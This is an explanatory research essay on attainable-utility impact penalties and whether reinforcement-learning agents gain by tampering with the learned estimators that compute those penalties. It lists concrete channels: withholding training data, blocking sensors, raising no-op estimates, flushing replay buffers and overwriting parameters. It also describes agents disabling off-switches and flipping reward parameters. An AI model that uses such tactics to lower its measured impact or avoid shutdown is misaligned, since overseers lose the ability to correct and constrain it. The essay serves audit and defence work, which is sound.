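# Incentives for an agent to tamper with the training of its own impact estimators

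## What impact estimators are and why an agent might interfere with their training

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when its actions change how well it could achieve a range of goals other than its own task. The penalty is meant to discourage the agent from wrecking equipment or accumulating power while it works, without anyone having to list every kind of damage beforehand. It depends on estimates of how well the agent could do at those other goals. Outside toy problems, nobody can calculate these values exactly, so they have to be learned from data, which often come from the agent's own behaviour. An agent that can influence the estimates may therefore be able to lower its penalty without reducing its impact.

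### Rewards, values and updates

Impact penalties are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by acting and receiving scores. At each step the environment is in some *state* $s$, the agent takes an *action* $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$, and the agent receives a number, the *reward* $R(s,a)$. Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and training aims to produce a policy with a high *return*. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Distant rewards therefore count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the return.

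A *value function* gives the expected return from each state. A *Q-function* gives the expected return for each state and action: $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows some policy. For impact penalties, this policy is the best possible one for the reward in question, so $Q(s,a)$ measures how well the agent could still do on that reward after taking $a$.

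Nobody hands the agent its Q-functions. A common method of learning them, Q-learning, starts from arbitrary values and corrects them one *transition* at a time, a transition being a record of one state, the action taken, the reward and the state that followed. The correction is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the old value. Suppose a robot's Q-function for "be at the charging station" has the value 4 for stepping left from a certain square. The robot steps left, receives no reward, and arrives at a square whose best action has the value 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the new target is 9, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the old value of 4 moves halfway there, to 6.5.

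This update needs only the transition and a reward function to score it with, so a robot sweeping the floor can supply training data for the charging-station Q-function, or for thirty others. The target includes the learner's own estimate for the next state, so an error in one state's value spreads to the states that lead to it. Larger systems store the Q-function in a neural network and draw transitions from a store of past experience, called the replay buffer, but the update works on the same principle.

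### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) built an impact penalty from such Q-functions and called the method attainable utility preservation (AUP). They observed that designers often get reward functions wrong and correct them afterwards, which is too late if a factory robot with a faulty reward has already broken an expensive machine. They argued that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many different goals will probably also keep its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it yet.

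The designers supply a primary reward $R$ for the task and a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$, whose only use is to measure what the agent could achieve. Each auxiliary reward has its own Q-function $Q_i$. One of the available actions is the no-op, written $\varnothing$, which means doing nothing for a step. The penalty for an action is the total difference it makes, compared with the no-op, to what the agent could attain:

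$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Q-values have no natural unit, since multiplying a reward function by ten leaves the best policy alone and makes every Q-value ten times larger. AUP therefore divides the penalty by a scale. When all auxiliary rewards are positive, the scale can be the agent's total ability under inaction:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing).$$

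The agent then trains on the reward

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)},$$

where the designers choose $\lambda \ge 0$ to fix how severe the penalty is. Designers may instead take the penalty of some mild reference action as the scale. A later version, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), divides by the number of auxiliary rewards, which makes the penalty a plain average.

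*Conservative Agency* applies the formula in one experiment where the agent earns a primary reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. After that the agent can achieve nothing, so every auxiliary Q-value drops to zero, the penalty equals the scale, and the agent's net reward is $1 - \lambda$. The agent finishes the task at the default setting of $\lambda = 0.67$, where it keeps 0.33, but never finishes it when $\lambda$ is above 1.

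The auxiliary rewards in these experiments were random functions of the state, unrelated to side effects, and as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour. Turner and colleagues took this as support for their view that an agent's abilities to reach different goals rise and fall together. The support is modest because the environments were small grids with a handful of objects, but much of the case for reading AUP as a limit on power depends on the same correlation.

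Because the formula takes an absolute value, it penalizes an action whether the action raises or lowers the agent's abilities. Some other impact penalties count only losses. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed one such measure, relative reachability, which averages the reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. Penalizing gains as well can discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the designers will switch the agent off if it does nothing. Disabling the switch would preserve all its abilities, leaving them far higher than they would otherwise have been, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In a gridworld called Correction, where the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps, the agents with loss-only penalties disabled the switch, while the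 full version of AUP, planning nine steps ahead, left it alone.

This is also why one can call AUP a power penalty. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early essay on the method, defines power as a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals. An action that raises attainable utility for many unrelated rewards at once is a gain of power in that sense. A later thesis on the method, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states this aim in its title. But AUP also penalizes lost abilities, so a large penalty need not indicate a grab for power. The description also does not fit every method related to AUP. The agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares its own estimated Q-values for acting and for doing nothing, but is penalized only for the negative differences, so it could become more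 powerful without penalty as long as none of its Q-values fell.

### From exact values to learned ones

The argument for AUP concerns exact Q-functions, but a working agent has learned ones. These *impact estimators* are value functions, one for each auxiliary reward, that the training process uses to compute the penalty. The agent's reward includes only the *registered penalty*, which is what the formula gives with the current estimators, and not the *true penalty*, which is what it would give with exact value functions.

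Turner and colleagues proved that under Q-learning the registered penalty converges to the true one. Their proof bounds the gap between the two by summing the errors in $Q_i(s,a)$ and $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ over all the auxiliary rewards. With thirty estimators, each wrong by at most 0.1, the unscaled penalty is off by at most 6, and the gap shrinks as the errors do. The result rests on standard assumptions about the learning process, including that exploration never stops and that the learning rate declines on a suitable schedule. The theorem describes where learning ends up when those assumptions hold, so it gives no guarantee if the agent's behaviour makes them fail.

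The formula also shows which errors would benefit the agent. The penalty falls when the estimates for the action and the no-op are closer together, so an estimator that returned the same number for everything would register no impact whatever the agent did. Low estimates don't particularly help in themselves. Errors that raise the scale can also reduce the penalty. If the true figures are a penalty of 2 on a scale of 10, the ratio is 0.2. An error that adds 10 to both the action's value and the no-op's leaves the difference at 2 but raises the scale to 20, which halves the ratio. *Towards a New Impact Measure* anticipated a version of this problem. Its scale was the impact of a small reference action, making one paperclip, and it included a rule that penalises any action the agent expects to increase that scale.

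### What counts as estimator tampering

Every agent influences its estimators because it produces the data they learn from, so a definition of tampering that counted all such influence would include ordinary learning. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) address the same problem for reward functions that change during training in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, and their solution also applies to estimators. They point out that designers always assume, explicitly or not, that certain conditions will hold, and expect the implemented reward function to match the intended one under those conditions. Typical conditions are that the agent does not change the reward function's source code or interfere with the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers when it influences the reward function by causing such a condition to fail.

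Everitt and colleagues did not define tampering for impact penalties, so the definition here is adapted from theirs. *Estimator tampering* is influencing an estimator's data, updates or parameters in ways its designers assumed would not happen, so that the registered penalty differs from the true one. For a Q-learning estimator, the designers would usually assume, among other things, that the stored transitions accurately reflect how the environment behaves, that the agent keeps trying the relevant actions, including the no-op, and that only the update rule changes the estimator's parameters.

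Violations can be crude. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning theory places the mechanism that provides reward outside the agent's environment, whereas for a general-purpose agent the computer that stores the rewards is part of that environment. The same is true of a replay buffer or a file of network weights, which an agent with access could overwrite. Subtler violations require no access to the computer. If a warehouse robot with an estimator for moving pallets never completes a pallet run while the estimator is learning, the training data contains no evidence that a forklift key has any value. The estimator then assigns much the same low value to taking the key and to doing nothing, so when the robot later takes the key, the registered penalty is close to zero.

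A low penalty can have several causes besides tampering, and an auditor should distinguish between them. The most obvious is that the agent had little impact. A robot that walks around a crate instead of pushing it into a corner lowers both the true penalty and the registered one, as the designers intended.

Estimators also make errors that the agent did not cause, especially in states that are rare in the training data. An agent that searches hard for high reward will tend to find actions whose impact the estimators happen to understate. This resembles what Everitt and colleagues call gaming, which they exclude from reward tampering. It may do as much damage as tampering, but the remedy is different. More data or better function approximation can reduce errors that the agent did not cause, but when the agent's own behaviour produces the error, more data of the same kind may make it worse.

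The penalty formula can also fail when the estimators are perfect and nobody has tampered with them. Turner and colleagues describe a case, again involving the off-switch, in which the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. At $\gamma = 0.996$, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The unscaled penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would make it 250, so the version of AUP that looks only one step ahead fails the Correction test.

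A capable agent might also arrange the world so that the true penalty is low. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes "observational wireheading", in which the agent builds a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and shows it whatever observations keep its attainable utility unchanged. Critics have also pointed to subagents, where the agent builds a second machine to hold power in its place, so that its own measured abilities hardly change. Even exact value functions would rate these schemes as low-impact, so no safeguard on estimator training can stop them.

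Neglect is hard to classify. An agent that has learned its task well will stop visiting large parts of its environment, and its estimators for those parts will become outdated. If the designers assumed that exploration would continue everywhere, the agent has broken a condition and the definition applies, even though its behaviour doesn't look like sabotage. The definition does not apply if they planned for outdated estimates. Everitt and colleagues accept the same dependence on designers' assumptions for reward functions. One cannot tell from the bare Markov decision process whether an agent has tampered without knowing which part of the environment is the reward function and what its designers took for granted. In practice, an audit has to begin by writing those assumptions down.

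The definition also doesn't specify a motive, so an agent may break a condition by accident and gain nothing from it. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. They look for such goals with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and rewards. An agent can have an instrumental goal in this sense without scheming or understanding its own training. Because the event raises observed reward, training may reinforce behavior that causes it.

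### The worry in the literature

The clearest published statement of the problem is a short passage in *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field. Naiff and Goel observe that an agent evaluates its impact through its own model of the world, and so has an incentive to change that model until it "believes" its impact is low, whatever happens in reality. They compare this to reward tampering, but think the incentive to falsify an impact model is stronger. Tampering with a reward yields only a good reward signal, whereas falsifying an impact model removes a restriction on how the agent may pursue its goals, and so helps it achieve them in the real world.

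Their argument is persuasive within its scope, but it concerns the world model, which the agent also needs to plan its primary task. They do not discuss that falsifying this model would make those plans worse. Learned auxiliary Q-functions of the kind AUP uses are more exposed to tampering. The primary task does not depend on them, so an agent can corrupt them without losing any skill at that task, unless they share a neural network with the primary Q-function, in which case it would lose some.

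Naiff and Goel found the literature on the subject lacking but did not try to fill the gap. They thought the subject as important as the choice of baseline or impact measure, which had received most of the attention. Elsewhere in the review, they assume that the agent does not tamper with its own world model, and they concede that some such restriction is necessary before asking how else an agent might get around an impact measure. An earlier survey by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, examines the baseline, the measure of deviation and the size of the penalty in detail but does not mention the possibility of tampering.

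*Towards a New Impact Measure* proposes a general defence against attempts to game the penalty, called intent verification, which penalises any action that does not make the primary goal more attainable than doing nothing would. This should catch an action whose only use is to corrupt an estimator. It would miss an action that makes real progress on the task and distorts the training data as a by-product. The warehouse robot would pass the check, since it only has to be busy with something other than pallets.

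As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published an analysis or experiment specifically on estimator tampering, though an obscure paper may exist. Researchers have continued to propose penalties and auxiliary rewards that depend on what the agent learns. For example, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) computes its auxiliary reward from value functions for possible future tasks, which the agent estimates as it learns about its environment. The nearest recent work deals with rewards. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) screen individual transitions before an agent learns from them, to exclude those that would teach it to exploit a faulty reward. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a tamper test on intrinsic rewards, which are extra rewards meant to help an agent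 learn. Agents with one such reward solved a gridworld task in all 20 training runs, but in only 4 of 20 when they also had a free reset action.

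## Where the agent's behaviour enters the training of its estimators

Auditing an impact penalty starts with tracing how the agent's actions affect the estimators' parameters. When an estimator is trained by Q-learning, the agent acts, sensors record what happens, and an auxiliary reward function scores the record. The training code stores the resulting transition or learns from it immediately, the update rule changes the parameters, and the next penalty uses the new values. An agent may be able to interfere at any of these steps, although not every interference lowers the penalty.

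Nobody seems to have published a list of these channels for impact penalties. Most of them follow directly from the AUP formula and the Q-learning update. The numbers in the examples are hypothetical.

### Channels of influence

The easiest way to influence an estimator is to withhold training data from it. Ignoring discounting, suppose the warehouse robot's true value for moving pallets is 20 if it does nothing, because it can push them slowly across the floor, and 80 if it takes the forklift key. The true penalty for taking the key is then 60 before scaling. If the robot has pushed pallets both with and without the key but has never driven the forklift, the estimator gives 20 in both cases and the registered penalty is zero.

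Less experience doesn't always lower the penalty. If the robot has never moved a pallet while carrying the key, a table of values that started at zero will still hold a value close to zero for that situation. Taking the key then looks like a loss of 20, and the agent is penalized for it. If the designers started the table at high values instead, which is a common way to encourage exploration, an untried action looks like a large gain and is penalized even more. A neural network instead extrapolates from similar inputs, and a robot with a key looks much like a robot without one, so the registered penalty would probably stay low.

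The robot also doesn't have to avoid the forklift completely. When Q-learning processes transitions in the order they happen, new information travels back only one step each time the agent repeats the sequence. If the pallet reward arrives a dozen steps after the robot takes the key, it affects the estimated value of taking the key only after about a dozen trips. Replaying stored transitions shortens this delay, but the estimator may still have learned little after a few forklift trips.

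Auxiliary rewards also depend on observations, so an agent that can interfere with a sensor can change what the estimators learn. If the robot blocks the camera that watches the pallets throughout training, every state scores the same and the differences vanish. If it inflates the auxiliary rewards everywhere by the same amount, it enlarges the scale. Blocking the camera only after taking the key would backfire, because taking the key would then appear to cause a loss. The robot loses nothing by covering a camera that serves only the auxiliary rewards, but if it also navigates by that camera, it will navigate worse.

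In some designs the auxiliary reward comes from a learned representation of the world, so new data can change the reward. Lindner and colleagues point out that an advanced system might benefit from changing its feature representation to predict better, and that its designers would then have no control over how fine-grained the features are. They raise this as a difficulty for measuring impact and do not suggest tampering. But a penalty computed from the agent's own features can change whenever those features do, whatever the reason.

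The value of the no-op enters the penalty for every action available in a state. In the forklift example, with the key correctly valued at 80, raising the no-op estimate from 20 to 60 cuts the difference from 60 to 20. If pallets are the only auxiliary goal, the same change also triples the scale, so the ratio of penalty to scale falls from 3 to about 0.33. Raising the estimate beyond 80 would widen the difference again.

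For actions that destroy abilities, a high no-op estimate raises the penalty instead of lowering it. Suppose breaking a pallet jack lowers the pallet value from 20 to 5, which gives a ratio of 0.75. If the estimator puts the no-op value at 40, the ratio rises to 0.875, so an agent that wants to break the jack would gain from a lower no-op estimate. An auditor therefore can't treat a high no-op estimate as suspicious without knowing which actions' penalties it lowers.

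The agent can influence this estimate by choosing when to wait. If the robot waits only when a human colleague is about to move some pallets, the stored data will show pallets being moved after each wait, and an estimator whose inputs don't include the colleague will attribute this to the waiting. Parking beside the key before waiting would also raise the estimated no-op value, since the robot could take the key a moment later, but this isn't tampering because it raises the true value as well.

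The agent's behaviour can also affect when and how strongly the estimator learns. With a learning rate of 1, each new target replaces the old value, so the most recent visit determines the estimate. With a rate of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of visits to that state and action, the estimate is the average of all targets so far. After 1,000 misleading visits, it takes another 1,000 accurate ones to halve the error. If the estimator learns from a replay buffer, the agent can also affect which transitions remain available, because a full buffer discards old ones to make room. One of the baseline agents in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* had a buffer of 10,000 transitions. If an estimator learned from a buffer of that size, an agent could remove every record of the forklift by doing something else for 10,000 steps.

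The timing of the agent's actions can matter even if the estimator eventually becomes accurate. For example, the agent might take the key before the estimator has learned what the key is for. If the training code stores the penalty with the transition instead of recomputing it at each replay, later corrections to the estimator don't change that penalty. These effects mostly preserve existing errors or delay their correction, so they lower the penalty only when the existing error makes it too low.

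An agent with write access to the estimators could directly set their parameters so that every output is identical. A more careful agent could alter the no-op value in only a few states, which would barely change an average error statistic. The agents in the published AUP experiments have no such actions available, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether an agent would use them.

### Two published training schedules

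The two main sets of AUP experiments handle these channels very differently. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues trained the agent and its estimators at the same time. The agent was model-free, meaning that it learned from experience without a model of its environment. Their Algorithm 1 uses each transition to make a Q-learning update to every auxiliary Q-function (thirty by default) and to the penalised Q-function that guides the agent. The reward in the penalised update includes the penalty computed with the current estimators.

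Training lasted 6,000 episodes. For the first 4,000, the agent explored mostly at random so that it could learn the complicated auxiliary rewards. For the other 2,000, it mostly took the action with the highest penalised Q-value. One version of the paper gives the exploration rate, the chance of choosing an action at random, as 0.8 in the first phase and 0.1 in the second. With five actions available and a rate of 0.1, the agent tries any particular action it doesn't favour on about one visit in fifty. If it passes through a state once per episode, it will try the no-op there about 40 times in the second phase, but it may never try the no-op in a state off its usual route.

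In these gridworlds the second phase probably did the estimators little harm. The environments are deterministic and have only a few dozen states, so an estimator can learn a great deal from a few visits, and the agent had 4,000 exploratory episodes. But the schedule doesn't meet the conditions of the paper's convergence proof, which requires exploration to continue indefinitely. In a larger environment, the penalised policy would determine most of the data while many of the estimates were still poor. The agent could then withhold experience, skew the no-op estimates or exploit delays in learning.

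Poor estimates did affect behaviour in one of the paper's tests. Performance was best with a discount factor of about 0.996 and fell as the factor approached 1. Turner and colleagues attribute the drop to the Q-functions needing more data to learn. They also advise taking care to avoid sparse auxiliary Q-functions. They don't explain why, but a Q-function that is zero almost everywhere would give most actions the same value.

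The same paper includes agents that cannot influence their estimators. These agents plan nine steps ahead in a simulator, and all but the relative reachability agent use auxiliary Q-values that the model-free agent has finished learning. An early version of the work had an odd result in Sushi, a gridworld where the agent should reach its goal without stopping a human from eating some sushi. At one penalty setting, the model-free agent interfered. Turner was fairly sure that this was an artefact of learning online, because planning agents with the same learned Q-values consistently behaved well at that setting. Turner later confirmed this and updated the paper.

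The Sushi result suggests that estimators can end up good enough while an agent that learned alongside them behaves badly. The agent learns part of its policy from early penalties, some of which are wrong. The result involved no tampering, and the comparison is confounded because the planning agents also had a simulator.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* trains the estimator before the agent. Its experiments use SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measure side effects by how much the agent disturbs green cells that don't affect its reward.

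Training has three stages. A random policy first takes 100,000 steps, and the resulting images train an encoder that compresses each screen into a single number, which is the only auxiliary reward. For the next million steps, a separate policy that tries to maximise this reward collects the data for the auxiliary Q-network. The network then stays fixed for 3.9 million steps while a new agent trains on the penalised reward, with the penalty weight $\lambda$ rising from 0.001 to 0.1.

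Nothing the penalised agent does can change the network's parameters, and the policy that collected the network's data was never penalised, so it had no incentive to distort the penalty estimates. The schedule seems to have been chosen for practical reasons, and the paper does not present it as a protection against tampering. The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that trains on data from the agent's current policy. The paper suggests that off-policy learning, in which one policy can learn from another's data, could allow the estimator and the agent to train simultaneously.

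A fixed estimator was enough to reduce side effects on all four tasks, compared with PPO agents trained without a penalty:

| SafeLife task | Side effects compared with PPO | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | higher |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% |
| append-still | 63% | lower |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about the same |

An impact penalty can be useful without estimators that keep learning, at least when the agent stays in familiar environments. In the main experiments, the researchers evaluated each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on. For append-spawn, where the agents first practised on an easier task, the researchers trained the encoder and the Q-network on both tasks. In a further experiment, side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. Task reward also fell when the encoder output only one number. The researchers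 speculate that one number may be too little to represent many different levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and the penalty less meaningful. The penalised agents still caused fewer side effects than plain PPO when every episode took place in a new level.

Freezing the network means no new data will correct its errors. If it understates the impact of some action, the agent has 3.9 million steps to find that action and exploit the error, which would be gaming the estimator rather than tampering with its training.

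The agent's observations can still affect the penalty after training, because the network needs an input each time it computes the penalty. In SafeLife, the auxiliary rewards came from reduced images of the screen, while the agent's policy used the game's internal state. An agent that could alter the image without altering the game could therefore mislead the estimator without distorting its own view. SafeLife offers no such action, but a robot with a separate monitoring camera might be able to mislead its estimator this way.

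The paper's ideas for future work would change how the agent could influence its estimators. Training auxiliary networks separately may take too much compute, the paper notes. A trial with the penalty took 8 hours of GPU time, against 6 for plain PPO, and larger environments could widen the gap. Training everything simultaneously might save compute, but it would let the agent influence its estimators again unless some other policy supplied their data. The paper also suggests learning only the advantage of each action over inaction, instead of a full Q-function. This would leave no separate no-op value for an agent to raise, but an estimator that returned zero for everything would still register no impact. SafeLife's version of AUP already has no scale based on the no-op value, so an agent could not dilute the penalty by enlarging one.

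### Separate penalty networks and shared world models

Both papers keep the estimators separate from the parts of the agent that perform the task. The gridworld agent has one table of values for each auxiliary reward, and the SafeLife agent has a separate auxiliary network. The SafeLife paper mentions that other researchers have trained one network to predict values for many goals, but it doesn't use one. This separation makes it easier for an agent to ruin an estimator without losing what it has learned about its task. For example, if the robot's pallet estimator becomes worthless, its primary Q-function can still contain everything the robot has learned about the uses of a forklift key.

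Naiff and Goel think the agent has a stronger incentive to tamper with its world model, but they have a different design in mind, in which the agent uses that model to predict both the result of an action and the baseline for comparison. A robot whose only world model predicts that the forklift key does nothing will register no impact from taking the key, but it will also have no reason to take it. Corrupting a separate penalty network would remove the same restriction without impairing the agent's planning.

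However, a shared model gives less protection than this example suggests. Auxiliary rewards often concern abilities that have little to do with the task, and the agent doesn't need an accurate model of those abilities to do the task well. Suppose that the robot needs the key because it also opens a supply cupboard. Its model can then be wrong about forklifts without hurting its performance, as long as it is right about the cupboard. Deliberately corrupting only part of a model takes more precision than wrecking a separate network, but neglect could produce the same error. A robot that often opens the cupboard but never drives a forklift will collect plenty of data about the cupboard and none about driving forklifts.

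Neural networks that share only some of their layers fall between these cases. Commonly, several value functions share the early layers, and each has its own output layer. Damage to the shared layers would hurt performance on the primary task, but an agent could corrupt the output layer for an auxiliary reward without affecting that performance. An auditor who learns that the estimators "share a network" with the agent should therefore ask which layers they share.

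For penalties like AUP, the separate estimators are probably the more likely target for tampering. Naiff and Goel's concern matters more for agents that simulate their impact with a learned world model, especially if the model can be wrong about auxiliary goals without being wrong about the task. No experiment has compared the two, so this ranking is based only on argument.

One of Naiff and Goel's suggestions would move a design from the second group towards the first. They worry that an agent's concept of impact may drift away from the human one as its world model changes, even without tampering. They propose using human ratings to teach the agent about impact without changing its world model, for example by training a separate impact classifier. This might prevent the drift, but it would create a component that the agent doesn't need for its task. They acknowledge that a model might learn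 to manipulate such a check and exploit its errors.

### Questions for any pipeline

An auditor can put the following questions to the designers of any system that computes a penalty from learned values. If the designers can't answer one, they are probably relying on an unchecked assumption.

- Which policy produces the estimators' training data, and does that policy pay the penalty?
- Which actions, including the no-op, does the agent stop trying once it has learned its task? What values do the estimators give to actions that it has never tried?
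- Which sensors supply the auxiliary rewards, and would the agent perform its task any worse if they failed?
- Does an encoder or a shared layer keep changing while the agent trains on the penalised reward?
- For each action that worries the designers, would a higher or a lower no-op value reduce the penalty? If the penalty has a scale, what could the agent do to enlarge it?
- How quickly can new data overwrite an old estimate, and how long does a transition stay in the replay buffer?
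- Does the training code save each penalty when the agent acts, or recompute it later with newer estimates?
- Who or what can write to the buffer, the encoder and the estimators' parameters, and could the agent gain that access?
- If the estimators stop learning at some point, how different are the states that the agent visits afterwards from those in their training data?
- If every estimator returned the same number for every action, would the agent's ability to do its task suffer at all?

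## Working out whether tampering pays: a causal diagram and a numerical example

An agent that can influence its estimators doesn't necessarily gain by doing so. An auditor can draw a causal diagram of the training setup to see where an incentive to tamper is possible. The auditor can then work through a numerical example to see whether tampering would raise the agent's return. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues asked for theory on the bad incentives that different penalty designs create. The most useful theory since then concerns reward functions, but its main tool, the causal influence diagram, also applies to estimators.

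### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Square nodes are the agent's decisions. Diamond-shaped nodes are utilities, here the rewards whose sum the agent tries to maximise. Round nodes, called chance nodes, represent everything else, such as the state of a warehouse or the contents of a replay buffer. A solid arrow from one node to a chance or utility node means the first may causally affect the second. A dotted arrow from a node to a decision is an *information link*, which means the agent knows that node's value when it decides. The agent's policy can use only the values it knows through these links.

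*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the diagram as a directed acyclic graph with these three types of node, in which no arrow leaves a utility node. "Acyclic" means that the arrows never form a loop, so a repeated process such as training needs a new set of nodes for each time step. To calculate anything from the diagram, one also needs the functions or probabilities that connect each node to the nodes pointing into it. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that researchers have already used diagrams completed in this way to model reward tampering.

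One variable can influence another only along a *directed path*, on which every arrow points the same way. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates its introduction to causal graphs with a farm where the season affects both the rainfall and how long a sprinkler runs. The path from the sprinkler to the rainfall goes through the season, but both arrows point away from the season, so the path isn't directed and running the sprinkler doesn't affect the rainfall.

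This leads to the rule that an audit needs most, which is that an agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing something only if that thing lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) explain the rule with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the test results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to influence attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't have an incentive to influence it because the decision has no effect on illness. The same is true of the reviews of the lecturer's latest paper. The lecturer knows what is in them, but posting a lecture wouldn't change them, and they have no effect on the test results.

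An earlier version of the theory asked only whether the agent would benefit from controlling something. As Carey and colleagues point out, a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even with no means of bringing this about. Their definition requires the agent to have some influence as well. In the notation of *Agent Incentives*, there is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ satisfies

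$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}].$$

Here $U$ is the total utility and $\mathbf{pa}$ is what the agent observes before deciding. $X_d$ is the value $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took that value while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. The comparison therefore isolates the part of the decision's effect that passes through $X$.

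Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. The path is necessary because the decision can't change $X$ if no path leads from the decision to $X$, and changing $X$ doesn't affect the agent's utility if no path leads from $X$ to a utility. For an agent that acts many times, one can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision.

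When a path exists, one can always find functions that create an incentive, but the actual environment may have different functions. If the lecturer's students learn nothing from lectures, the lecturer has no reason to influence attendance, even though it lies on a path to the test results. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which defines what it means for an agent to intend an outcome, gives a similar criterion with the same limitation. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists or show how strong it is, so an auditor who finds a path still has to work through the numbers.

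A conclusion that the agent has no incentive to tamper is only as reliable as the arrows in the diagram. Omitting an arrow means assuming that one thing has no effect on another, so an auditor who forgets that the agent can write to a shared disk will clear a design that deserves more attention. Causal connections are easier to list for training code than for a warehouse, because the designers chose most of the connections in the code.

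If a node affects rewards only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. For example, a robot may clean the lens of its navigation camera because a clear picture helps it choose where to go. If a reward also depends directly on the picture, the robot may have a reason to falsify it.

### A reward function that the agent can change

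Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to model a reward function that can change while the agent is working. The parameters $\Theta_*$ describe the reward function that the designers intend, and $\Theta_t$ describe the one that the computer actually implements at time $t$. The agent receives $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, whereas the designers want it to pursue $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$. A probability distribution,

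$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t),$$

determines how the implemented parameters change from one step to the next. It covers both corrections by the user and interference by the agent.

In the resulting diagram, the agent can earn reward along the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ by changing the world, as the designers want. It can also earn reward along $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ by changing the function that scores the world. By the path rule, a standard agent (one that maximises the reward it observes) may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function.

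Everitt and colleagues give an example in which it does. In their rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the agent pushes objects into a goal area and receives

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the reward parameters should be $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. The initial reward function has these values reversed. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects both parameters. Each parameter also has its own square, and stepping on it switches the value between $-1$ and $+1$. The designers assume that the agent will neither walk around the user nor step on the parameter squares.

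An optimal standard agent breaks these assumptions. It sets both parameters to $+1$ and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it would observe a reward of 3 per step, while the intended function would give $-1$.

Everitt and colleagues derived this behaviour for an optimal agent, but ordinary learning algorithms can find similar exploits. Opryshko and colleagues trained a standard deep Q-learning agent on a variant whose switch raised the reward for rocks to 10, and the agent learned to exploit the switch. Everitt and colleagues also note that an agent has no reason to tamper with its reward function if that function already gives the maximum reward in every state. Likewise, an agent whose estimators already register no impact for anything would gain nothing by corrupting them further.

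### Replacing the reward parameters with estimator parameters

Everitt and colleagues did not analyse impact penalties, but adapting their diagram is straightforward. Let $D_1$ be the data that the estimators learn from after the agent's first action, $\theta_2$ their parameters after that update, and $P_2$ the registered penalty at the next step, already divided by its scale. For an agent trained alongside its estimators, the diagram contains the path

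$$A_1 \to D_1 \to \theta_2 \to P_2 \to R_2.$$

All of these arrows are present in the training procedure of Turner and colleagues, so an incentive to tamper is possible.

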